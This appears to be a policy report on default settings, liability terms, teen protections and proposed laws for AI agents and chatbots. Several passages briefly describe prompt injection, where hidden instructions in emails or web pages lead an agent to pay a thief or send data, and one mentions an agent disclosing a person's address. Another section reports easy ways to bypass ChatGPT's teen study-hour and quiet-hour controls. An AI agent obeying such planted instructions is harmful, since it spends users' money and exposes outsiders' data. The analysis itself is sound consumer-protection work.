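### Where an AI agent differs

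A firewall blocks unwanted network connections without interrupting the owner's normal use of the computer. A camera with its own password records as well as one with a shared password. Multi-factor login adds a few seconds before the user reaches the same inbox. These protections rarely take away what the customer bought, which is probably one reason so few administrators switch off Microsoft's defaults.

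Macros are a closer parallel to AI agents, because for a minority of customers the macro was the reason to open the file. Microsoft withdrew its block on macros for about three weeks after those customers complained. People who use agents are in this position much more often, because tasks such as booking a flight tend to need the access that an attacker would exploit. Lockdown Mode, for instance, removes agent mode altogether.

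Office can also show the text of an invoice while blocking its macro, because the text and the program are separate parts of the file. An AI model lacks this separation, since an instruction hidden in an email is part of the text an agent reads. Marking the email as external helps only if the model never treats external text as instructions. A dependable block therefore has to come later, when the agent tries to send something, but sending is often what the user wanted.

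Some protections for agents, such as single-use card numbers and separate Windows desktops, resemble a firewall. Companies could turn on protections like these for everyone without making the agent much less useful. A preset that stops an agent from sending email would reduce its usefulness more, so the 94 percent of customers who kept Microsoft's login rules are a poor guide to how many people would keep that preset.

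## Who bears the loss when an AI product causes harm

A company has less reason to choose cautious default settings if someone else pays for the harm that looser ones cause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta publish separate contracts for individuals and organisations, and both kinds leave the customer to pay for most of an agent's mistakes. Organisations get better terms on data and copyright, and they have an administrator who can prevent some losses.

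### What the contracts promise

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes people who use dots responsible for what the dots do and share on their behalf. Users must also set suitable limits, review the agent's messages and watch their accounts for wrong payments. The clause applies to both individuals and organisations. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates it to 30 September.

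Several AI companies' terms make users or customers responsible for what AI agents do. Under section 4 of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for everything Claude does for them in other software, and they accept that it may not work as intended. Google's terms for the business edition of *Gemini Enterprise* make the customer solely responsible for supervising its agents and for everything they do. ConductAtlas recorded that Meta added a similar clause on 5 August 2026 to its terms for developers who build on its models. Before that, those developers were responsible only for their use of the models' responses. Digital Today reported in March that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had made users fully responsible for their agents a few days after Meta bought it.

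There is a reasonable case for these clauses. Sataua quotes Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, comparing an agent to a person who has been handed "your keys and a to-do list". The risk depends on what the user lets the agent access, which only the user can decide. But a careful user can also lose money because a web page contained hidden instructions, and only the company can make its model better at ignoring them. The clauses make the user bear both kinds of loss.

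Most of the contracts also have a liability cap, which is the most the company will pay a customer however large the loss. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state their caps directly. The figure for OpenAI's current agreement with organisations comes from a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, and Google's figures come from ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap ($200)* and *Liability Cap*. Meta's figure for individuals is uncertain because an August 2026 copy of its *Terms of Service* has no dollar amount, while ConductAtlas lists a cap of $100. Separate Meta AI Terms cover Meta's AI products and override the general terms where the two conflict.

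| Contract | Date | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, organisations | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, individuals | 8 October 2025 | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Anthropic, organisations | 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas | 12 months' payments |
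| Google, individuals | Undated | 12 months' payments or $200, whichever is more |
| Google, developers | September 2026 | 12 months' payments |
| Meta, individuals | August 2026 | Uncertain, perhaps $100 |
| Meta, developers | 5 August 2026 | 12 months' payments or $1,000, whichever is more |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. A firm that has paid $25 a month for each of 150 ChatGPT Business seats over a year could recover up to $45,000, or $300 a seat. A firm of two in its first month would have paid $50, and its cap would be lower than a free user's because the agreement for organisations has no minimum. The caps depend on what the customer paid, but the possible loss depends on what the agent can reach, so an agent connected to a bank account can lose the same amount whether its owner pays $20 a month or nothing.

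In the May 2025 version of its agreement with organisations, OpenAI accepted liability above its cap for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. It also accepted liability, up to the cap, for indirect losses such as lost profits if it broke its own security commitments. OpenAI's terms for individuals list no such exceptions and exclude indirect losses as far as the law allows. Google's cap for individuals does not apply to gross negligence.

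The largest difference concerns copyright. OpenAI indemnifies Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers, which means it promises to cover the cost if an outsider sues them over a claim that ChatGPT's output infringes intellectual property. The May 2025 agreement put no cap on that promise, but the clause does not name the Business plan. Anthropic offers similar cover for paid use by organisations, including on its Team plan, so a small firm gets more of this cover from Anthropic than from OpenAI. None of these indemnities covers the harm when an agent emails the wrong person or deletes a folder.

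Individuals get no promise that their own costs from claims will be covered, and those who use Claude agree to cover Anthropic's costs from claims related to their use of Claude or its actions, even if they broke no rule. An organisation has to cover only claims about the data it supplied or about uses that Anthropic forbids. So if Claude sends a defamatory email from a home user's account and the victim sues Anthropic, the contract lets Anthropic recover its costs from the user, where the law permits. OpenAI asks only businesses for an indemnity.

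The terms for organisations also include a data-processing addendum, a contract about how the AI company handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have one. Individuals get a privacy policy instead, which the company writes and can change.

Individuals get better terms than organisations on some points. Anthropic's organisational customers must take disputes to private arbitration and give up class actions, whereas its individual users can sue in the San Francisco courts. Since April 2026, Meta has let consumers sue in their home country. Both groups must agree to arbitration with OpenAI, although individuals can opt out within 30 days of opening an account or take a claim to a small claims court. The ban on class actions probably matters more to individuals than the cap does. Few people would spend months in arbitration over $240, so a fault that cost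 a million users $50 each might never lead to a serious claim.

### Whom an administrator protects

Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read, share and remove what employees write, and see records of how they use the product. OpenAI requires the employer to get the employees' consent for this. OpenAI also shows administrators the number of active users and messages per person, and lets them show staff the company's AI policy every 30 days. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require an organisation to tell its staff that they are using an administered service.

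These controls protect the organisation's data and its record of compliance, but they can also work against an employee. Suppose a junior accountant lets an agent send a client the wrong file. The employer has the log and can show that the accountant saw the policy that month, but it may have no comparable record of the manager telling the team to use agents to save time.

Contracts give employers a reason to keep safety features on. OpenAI withdraws its copyright indemnity if the customer or its staff disabled or ignored the relevant filters, citations or safety features. A firm could therefore lose its indemnity because one programmer turned off a filter, so a sensible administrator locks the filter on. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta features, which is a reason to leave those off. Home users have no indemnity, so these clauses don't encourage them to be cautious.

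An administrator's care benefits outsiders mainly when harm to them also harms the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A ruling like that gives airlines a reason to check what their chatbots tell passengers, which benefits later passengers who have no say in the settings.

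An organisation has little reason to prevent harm that nobody traces or complains about. If an AI sales agent emails 10,000 strangers and each spends ten seconds deleting the message, together they lose about 28 hours. No recipient loses enough time to object, and the log will record the campaign as successful.

### Whom a consumer default protects

The default settings on a personal account protect users from losses that would make them complain or leave, such as an unexpected purchase. Sometimes another company takes on part of the loss, as Meta says Link will if something Muse buys arrives damaged. When Muse gave out Matt Robb's address, neither he nor the buyer who came to his door was covered in this way. The buyer also had no say in Muse's settings and no claim under Robb's agreement with Meta.

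*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, describes how liability for disputed cash machine withdrawals affected bank security. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and lost less to fraud, because they spent the money on measures that worked. The comparison covers only a few countries, which may have differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that people guard against losses they will have to pay for.

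Suppose that each year a company earns an extra $1 from each user who leaves a feature on, and the feature costs one user in 1,000 an average of $3,000. The expected loss is $3 per user, so the company and its users together lose more than they gain. But if the company pays at most $100 for each loss, its own expected cost is 10 cents per user, and it profits from the feature. These figures are invented, and a real company would also lose customers and attract regulators, as Meta did with Muse. But those consequences depend on publicity, and thousands of separate small losses rarely make the news.

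Outsiders have even less protection. Anderson repeated the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer from a virus, but not $1 to stop their computer attacking somebody else's. The owners of the cameras that Mirai took over also had little reason to pay to prevent harm to others. The same is true of an agent's user when the agent forwards a friend's message or wastes a stranger's evening.

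If users knew that OpenAI would refund any bad purchase, they might approve everything without reading. Companies would also probably charge more or withdraw features, so careful users would lose out because of careless ones. A rule closer to Anderson's reasoning would make each side bear the losses it can best control. The user would bear the loss from a badly chosen purchase, and the company would bear the loss from a theft that used hidden instructions.

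### Why individuals get different terms

Bargaining power may explain why business customers get better terms than people at home. Large organisations can move thousands of seats to another supplier, and the May 2025 agreement let a customer leave if an update materially reduced the service or its security. But bargaining power doesn't explain well why small firms, which buy seats online and accept the terms without negotiating, still get the data-processing addendum and the promise not to train on their data. It better explains the copyright indemnity, which OpenAI offers to Enterprise customers but not expressly to Business customers.

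Organisations also have legal duties to other people, and these fit the data terms more closely. Article 28 of the GDPR requires an organisation to have a contract with any company that handles personal data on its behalf. A dentist with two staff needs that contract as much as a bank does. The GDPR doesn't apply to someone acting purely for personal or household reasons, so they need no such contract, even if their inbox is full of other people's data. If legal duties are the main cause of the gap between the terms for organisations and for people at home, the gap should be widest for data, the same for organisations of every size, and small where no duty exists. The contracts roughly follow this pattern. All organisations get the data terms, and neither organisations nor people at home get much help when an agent makes a mistake.

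A hospital can lose more money than a household, but a $5,000 theft might be negligible for the hospital and a year's savings for the household. Individuals' preference for convenience doesn't fully explain the differences in safety defaults either, because organisations like convenience too. OpenAI turned on ChatGPT Work and improved memory for Enterprise customers unless an administrator refused. Convenience also explains almost nothing about training on people's data by default, because the chatbot works much the same after someone opts out. OpenAI warns only that opting out may sometimes make its services less suited to a person's needs.

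Few people want to manage role permissions at home, which explains why personal accounts lack an administrator's detailed controls but not how the simpler settings are set by default. If home users are unlikely to manage their settings, companies have a reason to choose safer defaults for them, as Google did when it turned on two-step verification for 150 million people.

Meta's developer terms give the clearest evidence that companies value the data. The terms let Meta train on conversations with the models it offers at a discount, but not with those it offers at the standard rate. Until August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, the division was between unpaid and paid use, so Meta evidently offers the lower price in exchange for data. Meta tells developers not to send personal or confidential information to the discounted models, and gives them no way to keep particular conversations out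 of training.

ChatGPT Plus subscribers can refuse training without paying more, but developers who get Meta's discount cannot. If every subscriber refused, OpenAI would lose the data and receive the same fees, so it has a financial interest in having training on by default. That interest and the organisations' legal duties explain the data gap well. They explain less about agent features, where defaults vary by feature and the contracts treat both kinds of customer alike.

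### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates the providers who develop AI systems and the deployers who use them. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that uses an AI system to rank job applicants is therefore a deployer, while a man who asks the same system to help him choose a babysitter is not.

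The difference matters most for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include hiring software. Under Article 26, their deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform workers before using such a system on them. People who use a system at home have none of these duties. The exception is sensible, because it would be unreasonable to require them to keep six months of logs, but the Act does not transfer the missing oversight to the provider. Providers' own duties apply whoever uses the product.

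The exception leaves out less than it may seem to, because most office use of a chatbot isn't high-risk and so puts few duties on employers as deployers. Data protection law and customers probably give an employer stronger reasons to supervise ChatGPT.

Individuals do better under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence if a defect causes certain kinds of harm. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim. The claimant doesn't have to be a customer, so an injured outsider has the same right as the user. Manufacturers cannot limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a valid claim.

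The directive covers a narrow set of losses, however:

- It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- It covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes.
- It covers the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.
- A purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy does not by itself give a right to compensation.

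If a faulty agent wiped a family's photographs, the directive would let the family claim the cost of recovering them. A self-employed architect who lost drawings the same way could not claim. Robb probably couldn't either, because a disclosed address is a privacy harm. Someone whose agent paid a thief probably couldn't claim either, because the loss would be purely financial. All three would need another route, such as the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation for unlawful handling of personal data.

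A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard with a system as complex as an AI model. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts judge safety partly by a product's design and foreseeable use, so a dangerous default setting could count as a defect, although the company would argue that the user could have changed it.

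The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Muse launched in the EU two days before that date, so its launch version may fall under the old rules. A substantial software update can count as a new product, and agents receive updates often, so Muse may soon come under the new rules.

### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law, and the contracts matter more there. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts. Even where software counts as a product, many states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, which are the most likely result of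 an agent's mistake.

Consumers have more protection for some payments. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, someone who promptly reports an unauthorised withdrawal from a bank account normally loses no more than $50. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave another person the means to make it. It is unsettled how this rule applies when an AI agent makes a payment because it followed a thief's hidden instructions. OpenAI tells users to report wrong payments to their bank promptly, but also makes them responsible for the authority they gave the agent. A bank could cite that responsibility as a reason to refuse a refund.

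American users may end up relying more on companies' goodwill than on their own rights. A company can protect its reputation by refunding a publicised loss, but a user whose loss attracts no attention can rely only on the contract.

### Work done on a personal account

Many people use a personal account for work, perhaps because their employer hasn't bought an assistant or has switched off the feature they want. If an employee uploads a client's file to a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI's consumer terms apply. OpenAI can train on the file unless the employee has opted out, no data-processing addendum covers it, and the employer's administrator has no log of it. If the file leaks, the client will blame the employer, which has no contract with OpenAI for that account.

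The employee also takes on legal risk. By typing the client's file into ChatGPT, they promise OpenAI that they have the right to share it, which they probably don't. An employee who does the same with Claude has also agreed to indemnify Anthropic. An employee who uses a personal account on the firm's behalf needs the authority to accept OpenAI's terms for the firm, which a junior member of staff is unlikely to have. An employer that blocks agents at work may therefore reduce visible risk but add to the risk it can't see. If staff respond by using their phones, the client's file ends up in an account with looser presets and a lower cap.

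A person's status under European law depends on what they are using an AI product for, but their default settings depend on the account they bought. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* covers people who act wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. A therapist is not acting as a consumer when she uses a personal plan to write up sessions, and she is a deployer under the AI Act because the use is professional. She therefore has an organisation's legal duties, but her account has the default settings for individuals and she has nobody to change them for her.

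An account can also move from one set of terms to the other. If someone opened a ChatGPT account with a work email address, OpenAI may transfer it to the employer's business account. Anthropic may also link a Claude account to an employer's. Both companies normally give notice first, but might not if the employer has already told its staff that it can control such accounts. The administrator can then read the account's contents, which might include questions about a divorce or another job.

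OpenAI may also have trained on those chats before the transfer. Employees can prevent the transfer by using a private email address for their personal account, but if they stay signed in to both accounts, they still have to notice which one is open before they paste in the client's file.

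## Default protections for teenagers

AI companies have set stronger protective defaults for teenagers than for any other consumers. A 15-year-old's ChatGPT account starts with restrictions that an adult's account doesn't have, and a parent can do part of an administrator's job by linking their own account to it. Meta has a similar arrangement for teenagers who use its assistant, Meta AI, on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. These protections apply only to users each company believes are teenagers.

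### How a company decides someone's age

OpenAI asks users for their age when they sign up for ChatGPT. Under the rules in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 gets the restricted version.

A 15-year-old can claim to be 19, so OpenAI also estimates ages from behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late October 2026, lists signals including the topics a person discusses, the hours when they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the person gave. If OpenAI is unsure, it applies the safer settings, according to its *Our approach to age prediction*.

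An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager can prove their age with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona, an identity-checking company, runs the check and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age, and then stops making its own estimates of that person's age. Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025) explained in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that Meta also puts suspected teenagers under its teen restrictions, even if they say they are adults.

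Even a fairly accurate age estimate wrongly flags many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose 10,000 accounts claim to belong to adults, and 500 of them really belong to teenagers. A system that spots 80 percent of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults would restrict 400 teenagers and 475 adults. These numbers are invented, but errors like these might lead a company to set its system to flag fewer people, because wrongly restricted adults are more likely to complain than teenagers it misses.

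An outside test suggests that OpenAI's system misses teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and had testers write as young adolescents. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that about 1,000 prompts over seven days did not move any of the accounts into the teen version, although the testers mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT even repeated the age back. A week may be too short for a system that uses an account's history, but a user saying she is 13 seems a clear reason to apply the safer settings.

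### What starts on, and who can change it

The table shows some of the presets listed in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as of late October 2026, along with the institute's description of what happens when no parent has linked an account.

| Setting | Preset | With a linked parent | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content | On | The parent can turn it off | The teenager cannot turn it off |
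| Alerts about serious safety concerns | On once the accounts are linked | The parent receives them | No parent receives them |
| Training on the teenager's chats | On | The parent can turn it off | The teenager can turn it off |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off | The parent can schedule them | The teenager can schedule them |

Most other features are also on by default, including memory in most regions, image generation, and the browser that ChatGPT Work uses to visit websites by itself. OpenAI is therefore more cautious about what ChatGPT discusses with a teenager than about what it collects or does. OpenAI does not show adverts on these accounts, but by default it can train on a 14-year-old's homework questions, while it cannot train on the same questions from an adult using ChatGPT Business.

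OpenAI applies some restrictions based on age, whether or not a parent is involved. A parent can add others, which last only while the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. The teenager cannot change the parent's settings during that time but can unlink the accounts whenever they like, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. If the parent had turned off ChatGPT's Health feature, the teenager can use it again after unlinking. By contrast, an employee who leaves a managed workspace loses the account.

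Parents also see much less than employers do, and they cannot read the conversations. OpenAI may send parents a short alert if its trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if it closes the account over violent content. A parent who supervises a teenager on Instagram or Messenger sees up to ten topics from the past week, such as "Academics" or "Relationships", and the teenager sees the same list. The list does not include the questions or answers, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, updated around May 2026.

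Some companies have gone beyond defaults for chatbots that play characters. Meta's AI characters are invented personalities that people can chat with. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang promised parents a switch to turn off one-on-one chats with them, which would have left the characters on unless a parent acted. Three months later, Meta closed the characters to teenagers worldwide while it built a version for them (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). They were still closed in the spring. Character.AI, the companion chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Neither teenagers nor parents can lift these bans, so they are enforced settings.

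### Supervised families and unchanged settings

Few parents turn on optional supervision. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had it at the end of 2022. That month, the head of Snapchat's parent company told the US Senate that about 200,000 parents used the app's supervision tools, when it had around 20 million teenage users in the country. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reports that the number of supervised American teenagers had more than doubled in a year, but gives no total. If the share had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, 90 percent would still have been unsupervised.

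Restrictions reach far more teenagers when they are on by default. In September 2024, Meta began putting teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts, which are private and limit who can message the user. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the built-in restrictions.

The two figures are related, because a teenager under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings, and the parent has to set up supervision to give it. Most of the 97 percent may therefore have been unable to loosen the settings. If a tenth of these teenagers had a supervising parent, for example, the 3 percent who loosened the settings would be about three in ten of those who could. Meta's figure also doesn't cover 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change most settings themselves, or teenagers who had registered as adults and escaped Meta's checks.

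### Whether the protections work

A teenager can stay in a restricted account and still get little protection from it. In September 2025, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several child-safety groups published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a test of 47 safety features on Instagram. They judged that eight worked as Meta described, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading. Some of the report's authors campaign against the company, but it describes the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

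The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with over 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half of them before the teen version launched. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay throughout, and it usually declined to give harmful advice about self-harm or eating. To test the parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived.

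Accounts with weeks of such conversations did produce alerts. Before the launch, 990 prompts on one account led to two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 450 prompts on another account led to two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. That is faster than in November 2025, when a Common Sense Media test found that alerts took 24 hours or more, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

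Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. Others had, so the delay explains only part of why alerts were missing. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That fits the results, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

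Psychiatrists thought 201 of the prompts called for some kind of crisis help. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33 percent of its answers to these prompts before the launch and 23 percent after. The share of answers that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause either change. The institute discloses on its summary page, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), that it takes money from the makers of some products it tests, but adds that they have no say in the results.

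Some controls were also easy to bypass. Parents can set study hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a teenager through homework without simply doing it. The schedule adds a tag to each message, and a teenager who deletes the tag gets the ordinary chatbot, which completed every assignment in the test. Quiet hours were harder to bypass, but a teenager could avoid them by changing the device's time zone.

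### What the laws preset

| Law | Status | What starts on |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | For known minors, a notice that they are talking to AI and a break reminder every three hours |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026, main duties from 1 July 2027 | Time limits, no memory of past chats, no push notifications |
| Australia, online safety codes | In force for chatbots since March 2026 | Age checks and limits on sexual and self-harm content |
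| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 28 | In force, with advisory guidelines from July 2025 | Private accounts for minors, and built-in chatbots that do not switch on automatically |
| UK, Children's Code | In force since 2020, with full compliance expected from September 2021 | High privacy settings, unless there is a compelling reason for others |

The California Legislature's *SB 243* regulates companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include general assistants that can sustain a relationship with a user. Its duties towards minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, which gives companies little reason to find out. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025 but did not sign a stricter bill that child advocates preferred (CalMatters, 2025).

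SB 1119 removes that incentive by requiring a company to either establish a user's age or give everyone most of the children's protections, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Companies get the age mainly from the user's device. Under an earlier California law, parents enter a child's age when they set up a phone or computer, and apps receive one of four age brackets. No photo ID is necessary, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*.

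By default, a child may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and if no parent has linked an account, nobody can. This closes the gap that OpenAI leaves, because a teenager who unlinks the accounts can no longer loosen the settings. Companies must also promote parental controls and, by 2028, test whether families can find them. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. The law exempts chatbots that an employer provides only to staff.

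The presets are strict about time and memory but more flexible in a crisis. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. However, if the threat is credible and imminent, the text of the law lets the company choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct connection to a helpline. There also seems to be a gap in the timetable, because SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, probably from 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin.

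OpenAI supported the law. A coalition of trade associations opposed it as too prescriptive, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. However, CalChamber's coalition letter on SB 1119 (2026) welcomed the general approach of default protections and parental controls. The dispute was mostly about detail and cost.

The European rules fit chatbots less well than social networks, because Article 28 covers online platforms and a chatbot that shows its answers only to the person who asked may not count as one. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots and misses others. In February 2026, ministers promised to close that gap. In the United States, the federal children's privacy law protects only children under 13. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, proposed to ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 and require proof of age.

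### Who pays for the restrictions

Age checks reduce adults' privacy. OpenAI analyses how adults use ChatGPT to work out which users are teenagers, and an adult who wants that to stop has to give Persona a selfie or an ID. These are stored only briefly, which limits the damage from a leak but doesn't remove it. California's device signal avoids both problems, but it fails if a parent enters the wrong age or gives a child a phone set up for an adult.

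Teenagers can also avoid these protections or switch to another service. Consumer Reports noted that a child could get around OpenAI's first parental controls by opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in. Controls like these still protect the many teenagers who never try to avoid them, but those who do try may be the ones most at risk, much as the heaviest overdrafters were the most likely to give up their protection. A lonely 16-year-old who has lost a favourite character has a strong reason to find a smaller service that doesn't check ages. Meta's and Character.AI's own records can't show how often this happens, because they stop when a teenager leaves.

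Parents are not always protective. One of the institute's four invented teenagers was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and the institute still counted the missing alert as a failure, though an alert might have endangered a real girl in her position. SB 1119 does not require companies to notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, but the company then has to judge that risk when it knows the family only from the child's chats. OpenAI's alerts leave out the conversation, which helps a little.

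Under SB 1119, a parent may relax every default setting, so a child's protection depends partly on how much the parent understands or cares. But a 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account must keep the same time limits as a 13-year-old until adulthood.

When OpenAI recognises that a teenager with a linked account has turned 18, it removes the teen protections and the parent's controls at the same time and notifies the teenager and the parent. Other settings do not change automatically, so model training stays on unless someone has turned it off.

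## Rules that would require safe defaults for adults' AI products

California has set a default limit, which parents can change, on how long a child may talk to a chatbot. Adults have much less legal protection of this kind. The GDPR limits the personal data a company may use by default, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a secure default configuration from late 2027, but neither specifies whether an AI agent may send an email or spend money before its user has agreed. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a rule that would settle part of this question. Researchers and campaigners have proposed others, and lawmakers could adapt several more from software security and banking.

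### Proposals in late 2026

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and the 27 national laws that apply it, with a single regulation. Its Article 26 covers any business that offers consumers software able to conclude contracts for them, from a shop's own assistant to an independent agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, consumers would have to choose one of three levels when they first use the agent:

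- The agent asks before every contract.
- The agent asks only about some contracts, under conditions the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
- The agent never asks.

Consumers could change their choice at any time. Dolejš adds in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the business would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form, such as an email, and that an agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity before asking for approval.

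The Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, comment on a timetable under which the whole Act would bind companies by 2030.

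Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, influenced Article 26, and the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, he points out that EU consumer law assumes a human makes each purchase. He proposed clarifying when an agent's contracts are valid, building consent into the technical protocols that agents use, and making the rules stricter for agents that act alone. In May, DSA Observatory (2026) proposed a wider duty of "digital professional diligence", which a company would breach by exploiting consumers' vulnerability online or its own advantage over them.

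Consumer and digital rights groups have concentrated on websites and apps. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supports the Act on behalf of European consumer organisations. Its examples come from subscriptions, ticket prices and influencers, and none involve AI agents. The Act would require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the Commission for considering and then rejecting a rule that these features be off by default for everyone.

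King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require developers to ask people to opt in before training on their data, and that no company opt children in by default. They also want a federal privacy law in the United States. When they wrote, Congress had considered such laws several times, most recently in 2024, but every bill had died in committee. California has gone further than Congress with AB 566, which covers browsers but doesn't require their privacy signal to be on by default.

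State rules on agents' presets might also meet federal resistance. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes a draft policy from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, under which developers could be deceiving consumers if they changed their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws without clearly disclosing it. A preset is probably less open to this objection than a hidden change to a model's answers, because users can see the preset on the screen.

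Industry has also written voluntary standards. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts before it buys something and stops riskier choices until a person approves them. CISA's pledge, a similar voluntary code for business software, asks software makers to include certain protections at no extra cost.

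### Eight rules compared

Some rules in the table have a sponsor. The others are options that lawmakers could adopt.

| Rule | What applies at the start | Who may change it | An easy way to evade it | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions off until chosen | No sending or spending | The user | Ask for every permission at once, on one bright button | Option |
| Business protections for personal accounts | The preset that organisations get | The user | Loosen the preset for organisations | King and colleagues, for training only |
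| Active choice at first use | Nothing until the user picks | The user | Word the choices to favour the loosest | European Commission, for contracts |
| Refusing as easy as accepting | Unchanged | The user | Ask again under another name | European Commission |
| Choices survive updates | The user's last choice | The user | Launch the feature as a new one | Option |
| Protective controls free on every plan | Unchanged | The user | Hide the controls in a menu | Option, modelled on CISA's pledge |
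| Published figures on changed settings | Unchanged | Not applicable | Count only the flattering accounts | Option |
| Company pays for harm under a preset | Whatever the company picks | The user, who then carries the risk | Get the user to change the setting on the first day | Option |

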